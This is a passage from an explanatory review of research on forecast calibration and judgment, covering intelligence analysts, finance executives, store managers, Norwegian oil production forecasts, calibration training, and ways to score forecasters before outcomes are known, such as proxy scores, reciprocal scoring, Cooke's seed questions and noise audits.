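The experiment therefore shows that officials can reduce a known bias when someone tells them about it. This is useful because a commander who hears "70%" instead of "95%" may prepare a fallback. But there is no clear sign that the officials became better at telling true statements from false ones. Even with the reading, they scored worse than 0.250, the score anyone can get without any knowledge by saying 50% every time. Doing that would have improved the score by 0.041, more than twice as much as the reading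 did.

The officials answered the questions immediately after reading, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts. Longer calibration courses give people feedback on their own answers, which these officials did not get until the end.

Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, worry that blanket warnings against overconfidence will simply make analysts underconfident. If an official's 90% judgments are true 57% of the time, a warning that lowers them to 80% cuts the miscalibration penalty from 0.109 to 0.053. But if a cautious analyst's 75% forecasts come true 90% of the time, and the same warning persuades the analyst to say 65%, the penalty rises from 0.023 to 0.063.

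Friedman advises officials to treat a likely outcome as closer to 60% than to 90%, but the Canadian correction would raise 75% to 90%. An organization has to measure its own people's calibration to know which advice to give them.

### American analysts and a prediction market

Tetlock and Mellers cite a 2013 Washington Post column reporting that the best methods from the IARPA tournament produced more accurate forecasts than the US intelligence community. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) published a comparison with less clear results. They tested intelligence reports against an internal prediction market, where analysts from several agencies bet points on future events.

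The reports gave forecasts in words, so Stastny and Lehner turned passages into 99 questions and recruited five experienced analysts as readers. Each reader first made a personal forecast, then read the report and estimated the probability it implied. The market's probabilities were 11 percentage points closer to the outcomes than the readers' interpretations of the reports, and Stastny and Lehner concluded that the market was more accurate.

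Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalyzed their data and found that the comparison depended heavily on the readers:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
| Readers' interpretation of the report | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading | 0.150 |

Before they opened the reports, the readers did about as well as the market. Their scores got worse when they had to guess what somebody else's wording implied. (After reading, their own forecasts scored better than the market's, but chance could explain that lead.)

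The readers' interpretations also resembled their own opinions, with a correlation of 0.52. A reader who thought a coup was likely would tend to find that view in the report. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, their interpretations of what a report meant differed by 50 percentage points or more.

So the 0.252 reflects both the report writers' accuracy and the readers' difficulty in understanding them. Even if the market had clearly done better, the reason would have been hard to identify, because its users choose which questions to answer and when, while report writers usually can't. Mandel proposes giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, with some analysts using official probability words and others using numbers.

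### Predicting who would build nuclear weapons

Miller (2021) scored 199 US intelligence judgments from 1957 to 1966 about whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80% were correct, but the early ones were poor. Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* shows that the share of correct judgments rose from 39% in 1957 to 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960, and was still above 80% in 1961 and 1963. Calibration improved as well:

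| Probability given | Came true, 1957–58 | Came true, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35% of 17 | 76% of 33 |
| 95% | 80% of 5 | 82% of 11 |
| 100% | 43% of 14 | 94% of 31 |

Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures, and considers several other explanations. New spy satellites began flying in 1959, but they mostly watched countries other than those on which the estimates improved. President Kennedy made nuclear proliferation a higher priority, but only after accuracy had risen. The share of judgments too vague to score was slightly lower in the 1960s, so greater vagueness does not explain the improvement. Turnover is harder to rule out. The number of 1957 members still on the board that supervised the estimates did not change between 1958 and 1960, but Miller had no comparable records for the analysts who worked under the board.

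The 199 judgments provide less evidence than 199 unrelated forecasts would. They come from estimates from only seven years, in which analysts assessed the same countries repeatedly, including West Germany and Japan 20 times each. In the 1950s, analysts wrongly predicted at least twice that each of seven countries, including Canada, Sweden and Italy, would seek nuclear weapons. They could have corrected dozens of later judgments just by learning that such countries were less interested in the bomb than they had assumed. That would show they had learned about nuclear weapons, but not necessarily that their judgment had improved on other subjects.

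### Why the findings conflict

The Canadian forecasts came from regional specialists who consulted colleagues and had to satisfy a manager, whereas Friedman's officials worked alone and answered dozens of questions on many subjects in about twenty minutes, including feedback. Friedman says the survey measures intuition rather than considered analysis. Intuition matters because officials often have to act without time for a report, but a poor survey score doesn't mean that an official's finished work is poor.

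Another difference is that most of Friedman's officials were military officers, whereas all the Canadians were professional analysts. Mandel and Tetlock mention that analysts have also been underconfident in experiments, which suggests that the careful preparation of reports may not be the whole explanation.

Survey results also depend on the choice of questions. Analysts writing a report can leave out a prediction they feel unable to make, but survey respondents have to answer every question. A survey writer who prefers surprising facts can make almost anyone look overconfident. Friedman used more than 250 questions and found overconfidence in virtually every subset, so a few trick questions can't explain the result, though a general preference for surprising facts would affect all the subsets.

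Friedman gave the same survey to one group of officials at the US National War College and to 775 people recruited online, and the two groups were about equally overconfident. On these questions, at least, a career in national security did not protect people from overconfidence. Friedman also found that officials were more overconfident than the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, but those groups answered different questions, which could explain some of the gap.

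Whether people answered in words or numbers doesn't explain why Friedman's officials were overconfident and the Canadian analysts were underconfident. When Friedman had some officials answer in words, the statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time, so they were still overconfident. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of the Canadian research and found underconfidence whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers.

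Expressing forecasts in words makes them less accurate by the time they reach the reader. The Canadian scores depend on knowing what the analysts meant by each expression. Mandel and Irwin found that accuracy drops substantially if readers rely on their own interpretations, as the readers in Stastny and Lehner's study had to. Even when everyone agrees on the meanings, words are less precise than numbers. Friedman, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events to a few levels matching common expressions, including those recommended to US intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate.

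## Do people's judgments improve with feedback and training?

Most people who forecast at work eventually see what happened, but finance chiefs, store managers and oil companies have stayed overconfident despite years of such feedback. Short training courses have helped more, though largely by making people less sure of themselves.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Every quarter, researchers at Duke University ask American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, to forecast the stock market's return over the next year. Each gives a best guess and an 80% interval.

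Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, checked 13,346 of these forecasts from 2001 to 2011. Only 36% of the intervals contained the actual return, and even in the calmest quarters only 59% did. Executives who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own companies' projects, so the problem extended to their own work. Only 5% to 8% of the executives invited answered a typical survey, and those who didn't may have been more cautious.

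*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 14,800 forecasts and followed more than 2,800 individuals over time. The executives' average forecast matched the average return of 5.0%, so they were not too optimistic, but they were too sure of their forecasts. Up to mid-2011, 37% of their intervals contained the actual return, and after that only 24% did. The decline may be bad luck, because everyone surveyed in a given quarter is forecasting the same market return, so one surprise can make most of the intervals miss. In early 2008, for example, none of 280 intervals included the 47% loss that followed.

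In 4,643 cases, the researchers could compare an executive's interval with the one the same person gave a year later, after seeing the result. Executives whose first interval had missed the actual return widened the next one by an average of 2.0 percentage points, from 12.3 to 14.3. Based on returns since 1950, a realistic interval would have been 40.6 points wide, so they closed only about 7% of the gap. If returns follow a bell curve, the extra width raises the chance that the interval contains the next return from about 28% to 32%. Executives whose first interval had contained the return narrowed the next one by 5.6 points.

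Even the 2.0 points may overstate what people learned. Some of the widening is probably regression toward the mean, since people are more likely to miss in a year when their interval happens to be unusually narrow.

Boutros and colleagues explain the small adjustment by the strength of the executives' prior beliefs. Suppose a CFO's 12.3-point interval summarized 35 years of market data, and the next return landed 17 points from the forecast. One more year changes a 35-year average only slightly, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, would widen the interval to about 14.3 points, which is roughly what the CFOs did. But someone who had studied 35 years of returns would have started with an interval of around 40 points, so the executives updated as if they had strong evidence for intervals that the evidence contradicted.

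Two other results fit this explanation. Executives who missed on their first survey widened their intervals by about 3.0 points, but by the ninth survey a miss had no effect. Executives whose early intervals averaged less than 10 points had the most to learn, yet they widened them by only 0.3 points after a miss, compared with 7.4 points for those whose early intervals averaged more than 20.

### Store managers who remembered better results

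Unlike CFOs, who may never look back at last year's survey answers, the store managers in Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2023), *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, had good reason to notice their results, because their pay depended on them. They worked for a chain selling food and drink. Every quarter the company ranked them on profits, sales growth, a review by a regional manager and a rating from an undercover shopper, told them their rank, and paid a bonus that was typically 22% of the quarter's base salary.

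In 2015 the researchers asked roughly 230 managers to predict which fifth (quintile) of the ranking they would finish in next time, and to recall a result they had received about two months before. The researchers compared each prediction with a statistical forecast based on the manager's past ranks. By that standard, 48% of managers were overconfident (they expected too good a rank) and 21% were underconfident. The average prediction was too optimistic by half a quintile. Managers who had been through many tournaments were about as overconfident as the rest.

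The best-performing managers recalled their results accurately. When other managers misremembered theirs, they usually remembered them as better than they were. Managers who made this mistake were also especially likely to predict too high a rank.

Huffman and colleagues think that people may distort their memories because they enjoy thinking well of themselves, or because confidence helps them work hard. The data fit this account but don't prove it, since general optimism could produce both the flattering memories and the overconfident predictions. The company could test whether memory causes the overconfidence by showing half of the managers their past ranks just before they predict the next one. It might have little reason to run the test, because the overconfident managers performed no worse than the others.

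### Norwegian oil fields

Optimistic forecasts cost more when a company uses them to decide whether to develop an oil field. In Norway, companies have to send the government a low, an average and a high production forecast for each new field. The low and high figures should mark the ends of an 80% interval. For *Production Forecasting* (2020), Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues got access to the confidential forecasts for 56 fields that companies had decided to develop between 1995 and 2017.

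Only 32 of the fields had usable ranges. The researchers compared these with the oil the fields produced in their first four years:

| Actual production | Well-calibrated forecasts | The companies' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Below the low figure | 10% | 59% |
| Between low and high | 80% | 31% |
| Above the high figure | 10% | 10% |

If the forecasts had been well calibrated, about three of the 32 fields would have produced less than the low figure, but 19 did. Around 30% of the fields produced less than half of the average forecast.

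These figures make the companies' forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the researchers counted from the day production began and projects started an average of 202 days late. *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022) counted the delays for a larger set of 71 fields and found that more than 70% were below the low figure after two years. The government's early guidelines did not specify which probabilities the low and high figures should represent, so some of the older ranges may have been intended to cover a narrower span of outcomes. But that can't explain why the average forecast was also too high for 84% of the 32 fields.

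The forecasts were no better at the end of the period than at the beginning, although companies had adopted far more sophisticated methods for modeling uncertainty. The typical shortfall shrank until about 2008 and then returned to its 1996 level. The end of that trend is uncertain because the last few fields had been producing for less than four years. The forecast ranges did not improve either, and they contained the true value less than 80% of the time in every year.

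### Honest mistakes or salesmanship?

Bratvold and colleagues reject bad luck as an explanation, because luck would have produced about as many pleasant surprises as disappointments. They consider two other explanations. Planners may honestly overlook how often similar projects have run into trouble, because they concentrate on the details of their own field. Nobody can predict which well will hit unexpected rock, but past projects show how often such problems occur. Planners may also exaggerate deliberately, because a higher forecast makes their company more likely to approve the project.

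Bratvold and colleagues see evidence of exaggeration in their finding that forecasts tended to be more optimistic when oil was cheap, which is when a field needs high production to look profitable. This evidence is weak, because the link was faint with oil prices from the same year and strong only with prices from up to three years before. They had also smoothed the yearly shortfalls first, which makes chance correlations more likely. Nesvold and Bratvold later tested the oil price and 15 other features of the 71 fields, such as size, water depth and the complexity of the rock. None of them, alone or in combination, predicted which forecasts would be too optimistic.

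The data don't show how much of the bias is deliberate. Either way, the planners had little chance to learn from their forecasts. Production starts years after the forecast, by which time many planners have changed jobs, and companies make little effort to check how the forecasts turned out.

### Correcting the oil forecasts

If forecasters don't learn, someone else can correct their forecasts. *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022) tested three ways to do this on the 71 fields.

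The first was a reference-class forecast, which predicts a new case from the results of similar past ones. They used the production histories of 19 abandoned fields to work out a typical curve of rising and declining output, then scaled it to the total amount of oil the company expected from the new field. The low and high figures were simply 40% and 160% of the result.

The second method multiplied the company's average forecast by fixed factors. For production through the second to fifth years, it used 70% to 90% of the old average as the new average, about 30% as the new low figure, and 110% to 130% as the new high figure. Suppose a company expects 10 million barrels over four years, with a range of 8 to 12 million. The corrected forecast would be about 8 million, with a range of 3 to 12 million, so almost all of the correction is downward.

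The third method adjusted each company's low, average and high figures separately. It worked no better than the second, which did not use the low and high figures. The companies' ranges therefore seem to have contained almost no useful information about which fields were riskier.

All three methods removed most of the optimism and overconfidence from forecasts for fields that the researchers had not used to calculate the corrections. The companies' own forecasts scored worse than the reference-class forecast, which used no information about the new field except its expected total. The corrected forecasts scored only slightly better than the reference-class forecast, so the companies' detailed geological work added little accuracy.

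However, a correction works only as long as people keep making the same errors. When Nesvold and Bratvold calculated correction factors from fields that began producing by 2013 and applied them to later ones, the corrected forecasts were still too optimistic because the bias had grown. A company that uses such a formula has to keep recalculating it. Planners who know about it could also raise their forecasts to cancel it out.

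### A one-hour course for volunteer forecasters

The Good Judgment Project trained a random selection of its volunteers with an online course lasting less than an hour. The course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and watch for common biases, including overconfidence and excessive caution. They also took a short quiz, stated how confident they were in their answers, and found out how many they had got right.

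*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that in each of four yearly tournaments, trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers. If an untrained person scored 0.20, a trained one would score between about 0.18 and 0.19. That is a small improvement, but large for an hour of training. People who forecast more often were also more accurate, but they chose how much to practice, so this may only show that keen people forecast better.

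Mellers and colleagues reported that the course improved both calibration and discrimination in the first two years. However, the St. Gallen researchers could no longer detect the benefit when they used scores that account for when forecasts were made.

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, looked at calibration over three seasons, using 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people. For each forecast, they took the answer that the person considered most likely and compared its stated probability with how often such answers were right:

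| | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Working alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training halved the overconfidence of people working alone. About two thirds of that reduction came from lower confidence and the rest from being right more often. Teamwork reduced overconfidence entirely by making people more accurate, since team members were slightly more confident than people working alone.

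The benefit of training lasted unusually long and did not appear to fade during the forecasting year of about nine months. In earlier experiments with much longer training, the gains had weakened over time and hardly carried over to other tasks. The questions were realistic, since they concerned world events that mattered to US policy. But the volunteers were not forecasting as part of their own jobs, so the results don't show whether a sales manager who took the course would forecast sales better.

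Training improved calibration, but forecasters in their third year were no better calibrated than those in their first, even though everyone received scores regularly. One possible reason is that Moore and colleagues excluded the superforecasters, who may have been the people who had improved most.

### A video course for intelligence analysts

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian analysts. The course took three to four hours and included six tests, with 200 practice questions in all. After each test, the analysts saw the right answers and how their confidence compared with their accuracy.

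The course also taught two techniques. In the first, the analysts imagined choosing between winning $1,000 if their answer was right and winning $1,000 on the spin of a wheel. Someone who is 80% confident should be indifferent between the answer and a wheel that pays 80% of the time. An analyst who said 80% but would rather spin that wheel is less confident than they said. In the second, the analysts assumed their answer was wrong and thought of reasons why.

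Before and after the course, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about which of two cities had more people, and gave 90% intervals for the populations of 20 cities. At first they were overconfident in their intervals, which were much too narrow, but underconfident about the statements, as Canadian analysts had been in their official reports. After the course their intervals were much better calibrated, but they were even more underconfident about the statements.

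An average over both tasks would have hidden this because opposite errors canceled out, making the analysts look almost perfectly calibrated. Average overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, but by then the analysts were more than 12 points underconfident on the statements, so they must still have been about 14 points or more overconfident on the intervals.

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts generally less confident and did not teach them to recognize when they were likely to be right, though the study did not measure discrimination directly. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. The analysts also did not get more of the true-or-false statements right (80% before the course and 76% after, a difference that could be due to chance), but a calibration course would not be expected to teach them facts such as the sizes of cities.

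The course materials may be partly responsible for the analysts' growing underconfidence on the statements, which is the side effect that Mandel and Tetlock feared. The materials dealt mainly with overconfidence, and thinking of reasons why an answer is wrong can only lower confidence. Friedman's two minutes of reading also lowered confidence, but the officials who read it needed to be less confident.

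Most of the analysts took the second test within a day or two of the course, and there was no untrained comparison group. Nobody checked their later reports, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted or carried over to their work.

### What kind of feedback helps

The groups differed in how soon they learned the outcome, how clear it was, how many forecasts they made and what they stood to gain:

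| | Wait for the outcome | Clarity of the outcome | Forecasts per person | Personal stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil planners | Years | Blurred by delays and later investment | Few | Getting the project approved |
| CFOs | One year | Clear | About five | None in the survey |
| Store managers | Up to a few months | Clear | One rank per quarter | Pay and self-esteem |
| Good Judgment Project | About four months | Clear | About 65 questions | A place on the leaderboard |
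| Analysts on the video course | Minutes | Clear | 200 practice questions | A certificate |

The oil planners had the worst conditions in every column of the table, and they showed no measurable improvement in two decades. Weather forecasters, at the other extreme, find out the next day whether it rained and are known for being well calibrated. Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that prompt, clear scores also helped their volunteers. Their data support this only to a limited extent, because the volunteers were well calibrated from the start and every group received scores. Measuring the effect of the feedback would require a comparison with people who got no scores.

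The store managers show that quick, clear results are not enough to improve people's judgment when they want a particular answer to be true. The managers had a strong incentive to perform well, which is different from an incentive to predict their rank accurately. The volunteers gained nothing from a flattering forecast because their place on the leaderboard depended only on accuracy, whereas a planner whose project depends on the forecast does stand to gain from one.

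Feedback on many estimates is more useful than feedback on one, because one miss is weak evidence that an interval was too narrow. A CFO who misses once can blame an unusual year, but an analyst who sees that only half of 20 intervals contained the answer has no such excuse and can immediately widen the next 20.

People can learn from a calibration score how confident to be, but not which evidence they misread or what they should have looked up, so it gives them little help in distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The Good Judgment Project's course taught ways to make that distinction, such as checking how often similar events had happened. This may be why the project's volunteers improved in discrimination as well as calibration.

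## Can judgment be measured before the outcomes are known?

All the scores described so far require an outcome, but many important forecasts take years or decades to settle. A company may build a factory because it expects strong demand in 2040, and by then the people who made that forecast will have left. Researchers have therefore looked for faster measures, such as comparing forecasters with each other, asking them questions that already have answers, or giving them tests.

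### Why old long-range forecasts teach so little

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, searched for collections of forecasts covering ten years or more, which should show who was good at predicting that far ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), he concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them.

Many forecasts were too vague to be judged right or wrong. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Another was for a central data storage facility with "wide access", which could mean thousands of users or billions.

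Precise forecasts were hard to score for other reasons. One from 1967 was that about 232 million people aged 14 or over would live in the United States by 2000. The two sources available for checking it gave different figures, and one counted people from age 15. A forecast from 1972 was that atmospheric carbon dioxide would be at 380 parts per million in 2000. The actual level was about 370, but the forecast had no range or probability, so nobody can tell whether the forecaster was overconfident.

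The collections also lacked a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, so an accurate forecast may just have been easy to make. And the forecasters had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises ever checked the results.

Tetlock's study of political experts avoided most of these faults, and some of its questions were about events 25 years ahead. But when Tetlock published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, so the "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years.

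### Scoring people against the consensus

A proxy score replaces the unknown outcome with the consensus of other forecasters. The organizer collects everyone's forecasts, combines them into a consensus for each question, and scores each person by the squared distance from it:

Proxy score = (1/N) × Σ(p − c)²

Here p is the person's forecast and c is the consensus. As with the Brier score, lower is better.

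Suppose five people forecast whether a new factory will reach full production by the end of 2035. The organizer compares each of them with the average of the other four:

| | Forecast | Average of the other four | Proxy score | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 55% | 0.063 | 0.040 | 0.640 |
| Ben | 72% | 57% | 0.023 | 0.078 | 0.518 |
| Cara | 68% | 58% | 0.010 | 0.102 | 0.462 |
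| Dana | 60% | 60% | 0.000 | 0.160 | 0.360 |
| Eli | 20% | 70% | 0.250 | 0.640 | 0.040 |

Dana gets the best proxy score, though either Ann or Eli will have the best Brier score in 2035. On a single question, the proxy score favors the person in the middle. It becomes informative over many questions, because a crowd's average is usually more accurate than most of its members, and someone regularly close to that average is probably accurate too.

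Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, worked out when this is valid. If t is the true chance of the event and the consensus is right on average, then:

Expected proxy score = (p − t)² + variance of the consensus

The forecaster affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals t, so honest forecasts earn the best expected score. The Brier score has the same first term, but its second term is t(1 − t), which can be as large as 0.25. If the consensus is typically within 10 percentage points of the true chance, its variance is about 0.01. For even-chance events, luck would then affect a comparison between two people a fifth as much as under the Brier score, so a proxy score can be useful after relatively few questions.

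Proxy scores depend heavily on the consensus being right on average. If the crowd's probabilities are typically 15 points too high, the best proxy score goes to people whose probabilities are also 15 points too high.

Witkowski and colleagues expected a plain average to be too cautious, so they pushed it toward 0% or 100%. They used the same formula that Mandel and Barnes used to correct the Canadian intelligence forecasts, with its strength set to 2. In the factory example, the formula raises the average of all five forecasts from 60% to 69%. Cara, who forecast 68%, would then have the best proxy score.

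### Do proxy scores predict accuracy?

Witkowski and colleagues tested the method on 5,728 forecasts by 426 Good Judgment Project volunteers, made on 98 questions in the first week after each opened. They computed proxy scores on some questions and checked them against accuracy on others. When the proxy scores were based on 30 questions, the person with the better score in a pair was also the more accurate one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

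Atanasov and Himmelstein compared proxy scores with other ways of finding good forecasters. Using their 515 project volunteers, they measured how strongly each correlated with accuracy on a separate set of questions:

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 |
| Proxy score, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Proxy score, first forecast on each question | 0.52 |
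| Reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge test | 0.10 |
| People's ratings of their own expertise | 0.00 |

Of the measures available before outcomes are known, proxy scores come closest to past accuracy. Asking people how expert they are is useless.

A smaller, more controlled study gave similar results. In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) followed 175 people who forecast the same events five times, three weeks apart. The events included the 2020 US presidential election, the price of Bitcoin and the number of new COVID-19 cases. People's proxy scores correlated at 0.66 with their accuracy on the same 11 questions. When the researchers computed the proxy scores on about half of the questions and measured accuracy on the rest, the correlation was about 0.44.

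They also used proxy scores to pick forecasters for later rounds. A single person with a good proxy score was roughly as accurate as the average of a much larger random group. This worked mainly because it screened out people who made large errors. The scores were less useful for telling the best forecasters from the merely good ones.

In both studies, participants were trying to predict events, and organizers rewarded or ranked them on their actual accuracy. If a company tied bonuses to proxy scores, employees would have a reason to find out what their colleagues thought and repeat it. Their scores would improve, but the consensus would contain less information because fewer people had thought for themselves.

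### Asking people to predict each other

In reciprocal scoring, the organizer asks people to predict the consensus of another group, ideally one with a good track record, and pays them according to how close they come. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce honest forecasts. If several teams cannot communicate and each expects the others to aim for accuracy, each team's best strategy is to work out the most accurate answer.

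Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on questions whose outcomes became known. They randomly assigned forecasters either to predict other forecasters' answers or to predict the events themselves under a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023) also found that asking people what they expect others to believe can work as an incentive.

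The method can therefore be used for questions whose answers will never be known, such as how many lives a rejected policy would have saved. But people can also converge on an answer that isn't the most accurate one. If a ministry has published an estimate of 40%, everyone can write down 40% without doing any research and still be paid. Witkowski and colleagues note that such schemes always allow this, and that the evidence on whether it is a problem in practice is mixed.

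### The person who is right alone

Eli's forecast of 20% gets by far the worst proxy score in the example. Eli may have misread the question, or may be the only one who knows that the factory's main supplier is close to bankruptcy. The proxy score is the same in both cases, so an organization that relied on it would discourage Eli from speaking up even when Eli had information the others needed.

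The correlations above show that, on ordinary political and economic questions, people far from the consensus are usually less accurate. But a correlation of 0.60 leaves almost two thirds of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Atanasov and Himmelstein also found that, among people equally close to the consensus, those whose first forecasts were more confident tended to be more accurate. They suggest this may be because the consensus they used was too cautious. If so, scoring people by their distance from the consensus can penalize some who are right to be more confident than the crowd.

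The objection is most serious when the whole crowd makes the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviewed 38 settled questions from a contest about threats to humanity. AI systems scored much higher on several standard tests than the participants expected, and the superforecasters underestimated this progress the most. Until the results came in, a proxy score based on the superforecasters' consensus would have given lower scores to anyone who predicted the progress accurately.

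Another method, the Bayesian truth serum, can favor an answer that only a minority gives. People state their own answer and estimate how many others will agree with it. The organizer then favors answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 35% of a company's engineers say that a project will fail, but the engineers expected only 15% to say so. The organizer would favor "fail", which may be more common than expected because engineers with inside knowledge know that most of their colleagues lack it. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, the method has done better than other methods on questions whose obvious answer is wrong. It works only if several people share the unpopular view, so it would not help Eli.

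### Seed questions in Cooke's method

An organizer can ask experts about facts that the organizer knows and they don't, instead of comparing the experts with each other. In 1991 Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis in the Netherlands, published a method he had built on this idea. Analysts have used it for questions such as how likely a dam is to fail or a volcano to erupt.

Each expert first answers seed questions from their own field, such as questions about past measurements they are unlikely to have seen. For each question, they give a 90% interval and a middle figure that the true value is equally likely to be above or below. They then answer the organizer's real questions in the same way.

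Two scores determine how much weight each expert gets. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. The organizer multiplies the two scores and usually gives no weight to any expert whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

With 20 seed questions, a calibrated expert should have about one true value below the interval, nine between its lower end and the middle figure, nine between the middle figure and its upper end, and one above it. An expert whose counts are 1, 10, 8 and 1 gets a calibration score of about 0.97, while one whose counts are 6, 4, 5 and 5 gets about 0.00001. The second expert's intervals contained the true value 45% of the time instead of 90%. Even very narrow intervals could not make up for such a low calibration score.

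Most of the evidence concerns the experts' weighted combination rather than how well the seed questions predict any one expert's accuracy. Studies usually test whether weighting experts by their performance on the seed questions beats weighting them equally. Early comparisons strongly favored performance weights, but they used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result. The decision analyst Robert Clemen objected to this in 2008 and found no clear advantage when he held questions back for the test. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke responded with a larger analysis of 33 studies. They also held questions back, and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies.

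This supports the method for combining experts, but even the held-back questions were seed questions. They may be easier or more familiar than the questions of interest, which often have no answer yet. There are also few seed questions, often about ten, so an expert can get a large weight by luck.

General knowledge tests seem to be a poor substitute for seed questions from the expert's own field. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that overconfidence on political knowledge tests correlated at only about 0.15 with later forecasting errors. The Canadian analysts who took the video course were overconfident on one type of question and underconfident on another, which is another reason to make seed questions resemble the real ones.

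### A one-hour test of forecasting ability

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities have tried to build a test that anyone can take. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour version that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. Scores on this version explained 75% of the variation in people's accuracy in forecasting a wide range of events, a correlation of 0.87.

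The reasoning tasks measure general intelligence as well as specific skills, including sensitivity to base rates and reasoning by Bayes' rule. These two skills helped predict accuracy even among people with equal scores on ordinary intelligence tests.

The forecasting questions ask about quantities such as prices. Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues explain in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* that a person answers each question with five numbers in rising order, which together describe how likely different values are. To compare a question in dollars with one in percentages, they divided each error by how much the quantity had varied in the past. This part of the test is quick to take, but the organizer can't score it until the outcomes are known. Only the reasoning tasks give an immediate result.

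The top fifth of test takers made forecasts about as accurate as those of known superforecasters. But only two thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so a company that hired only from the top quarter would turn away about one in three of them.

### Shorter and adaptive versions

In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) looked for the quickest useful set of reasoning tasks. They gave 20 such tasks to 170 people recruited on Facebook, who also forecast 15 quantities, and calculated how much information each task provided per minute.

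Two of the best tasks took only two or three minutes each. One tests for denominator neglect, the tendency to prefer 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 because 8 is the larger number. The other, the cognitive reflection test, consists of problems with an obvious but wrong answer. Adding tasks helped less and less:

| Time spent on tasks | Correlation with forecasting accuracy |
|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 0.61 |
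| 38 minutes | 0.67 |
| 103 minutes | 0.70 |

The result held up in a second group of 1,194 people, where the full set correlated with accuracy at 0.67.

An adaptive test chooses each task based on how the person did on the previous ones, as some university admissions tests do. Merkle and colleagues simulated such a test by feeding the answers of 146 people from the first group into an item response model. An hour of tasks predicted accuracy almost as well as the full set. But the simulated test picked tasks in nearly the same order for everyone, so a fixed short test would do about as well. Nobody has yet shown that the adaptive version works when people take it live.

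These correlations are far higher than the 0.22 that earlier researchers found for tests and traits in the IARPA tournament. Better tasks may explain part of the difference, and so may the participants. Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that a test predicts less well when the people taking it are similar. People recruited on Facebook probably vary more in ability and effort than people who volunteer for a forecasting tournament, and someone who clicks through carelessly will do badly on both the tasks and the forecasts. A firm that gave the test to its senior analysts should expect a weaker correlation, especially since Merkle and colleagues found that most tasks provide more information about weak forecasters than strong ones.

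### Noise audits

Some professional judgments can never be checked against a correct answer. An insurance underwriter who quotes a premium does not find out what the right premium was, because one customer's claims depend mostly on luck. A noise audit measures how much such judgments depend on who makes them. The organizer gives the same realistic case to several professionals, who judge it independently, and compares their answers.

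In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an audit at an insurance company. Executives expected two underwriters' quotes for the same case to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55% of the pair's average. One underwriter might quote $9,500 and another $16,700, so what a customer paid depended heavily on which underwriter handled the case. Among staff who estimated the cost of claims, the typical difference was 43%.

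Disagreement on this scale proves that there are errors, even if nobody knows the right answer. If one quote is $9,500 and the other is $16,700, at least one of them is wrong by $3,600 or more. Agreement proves much less, because of how errors add up:

Average squared error = bias² + noise²

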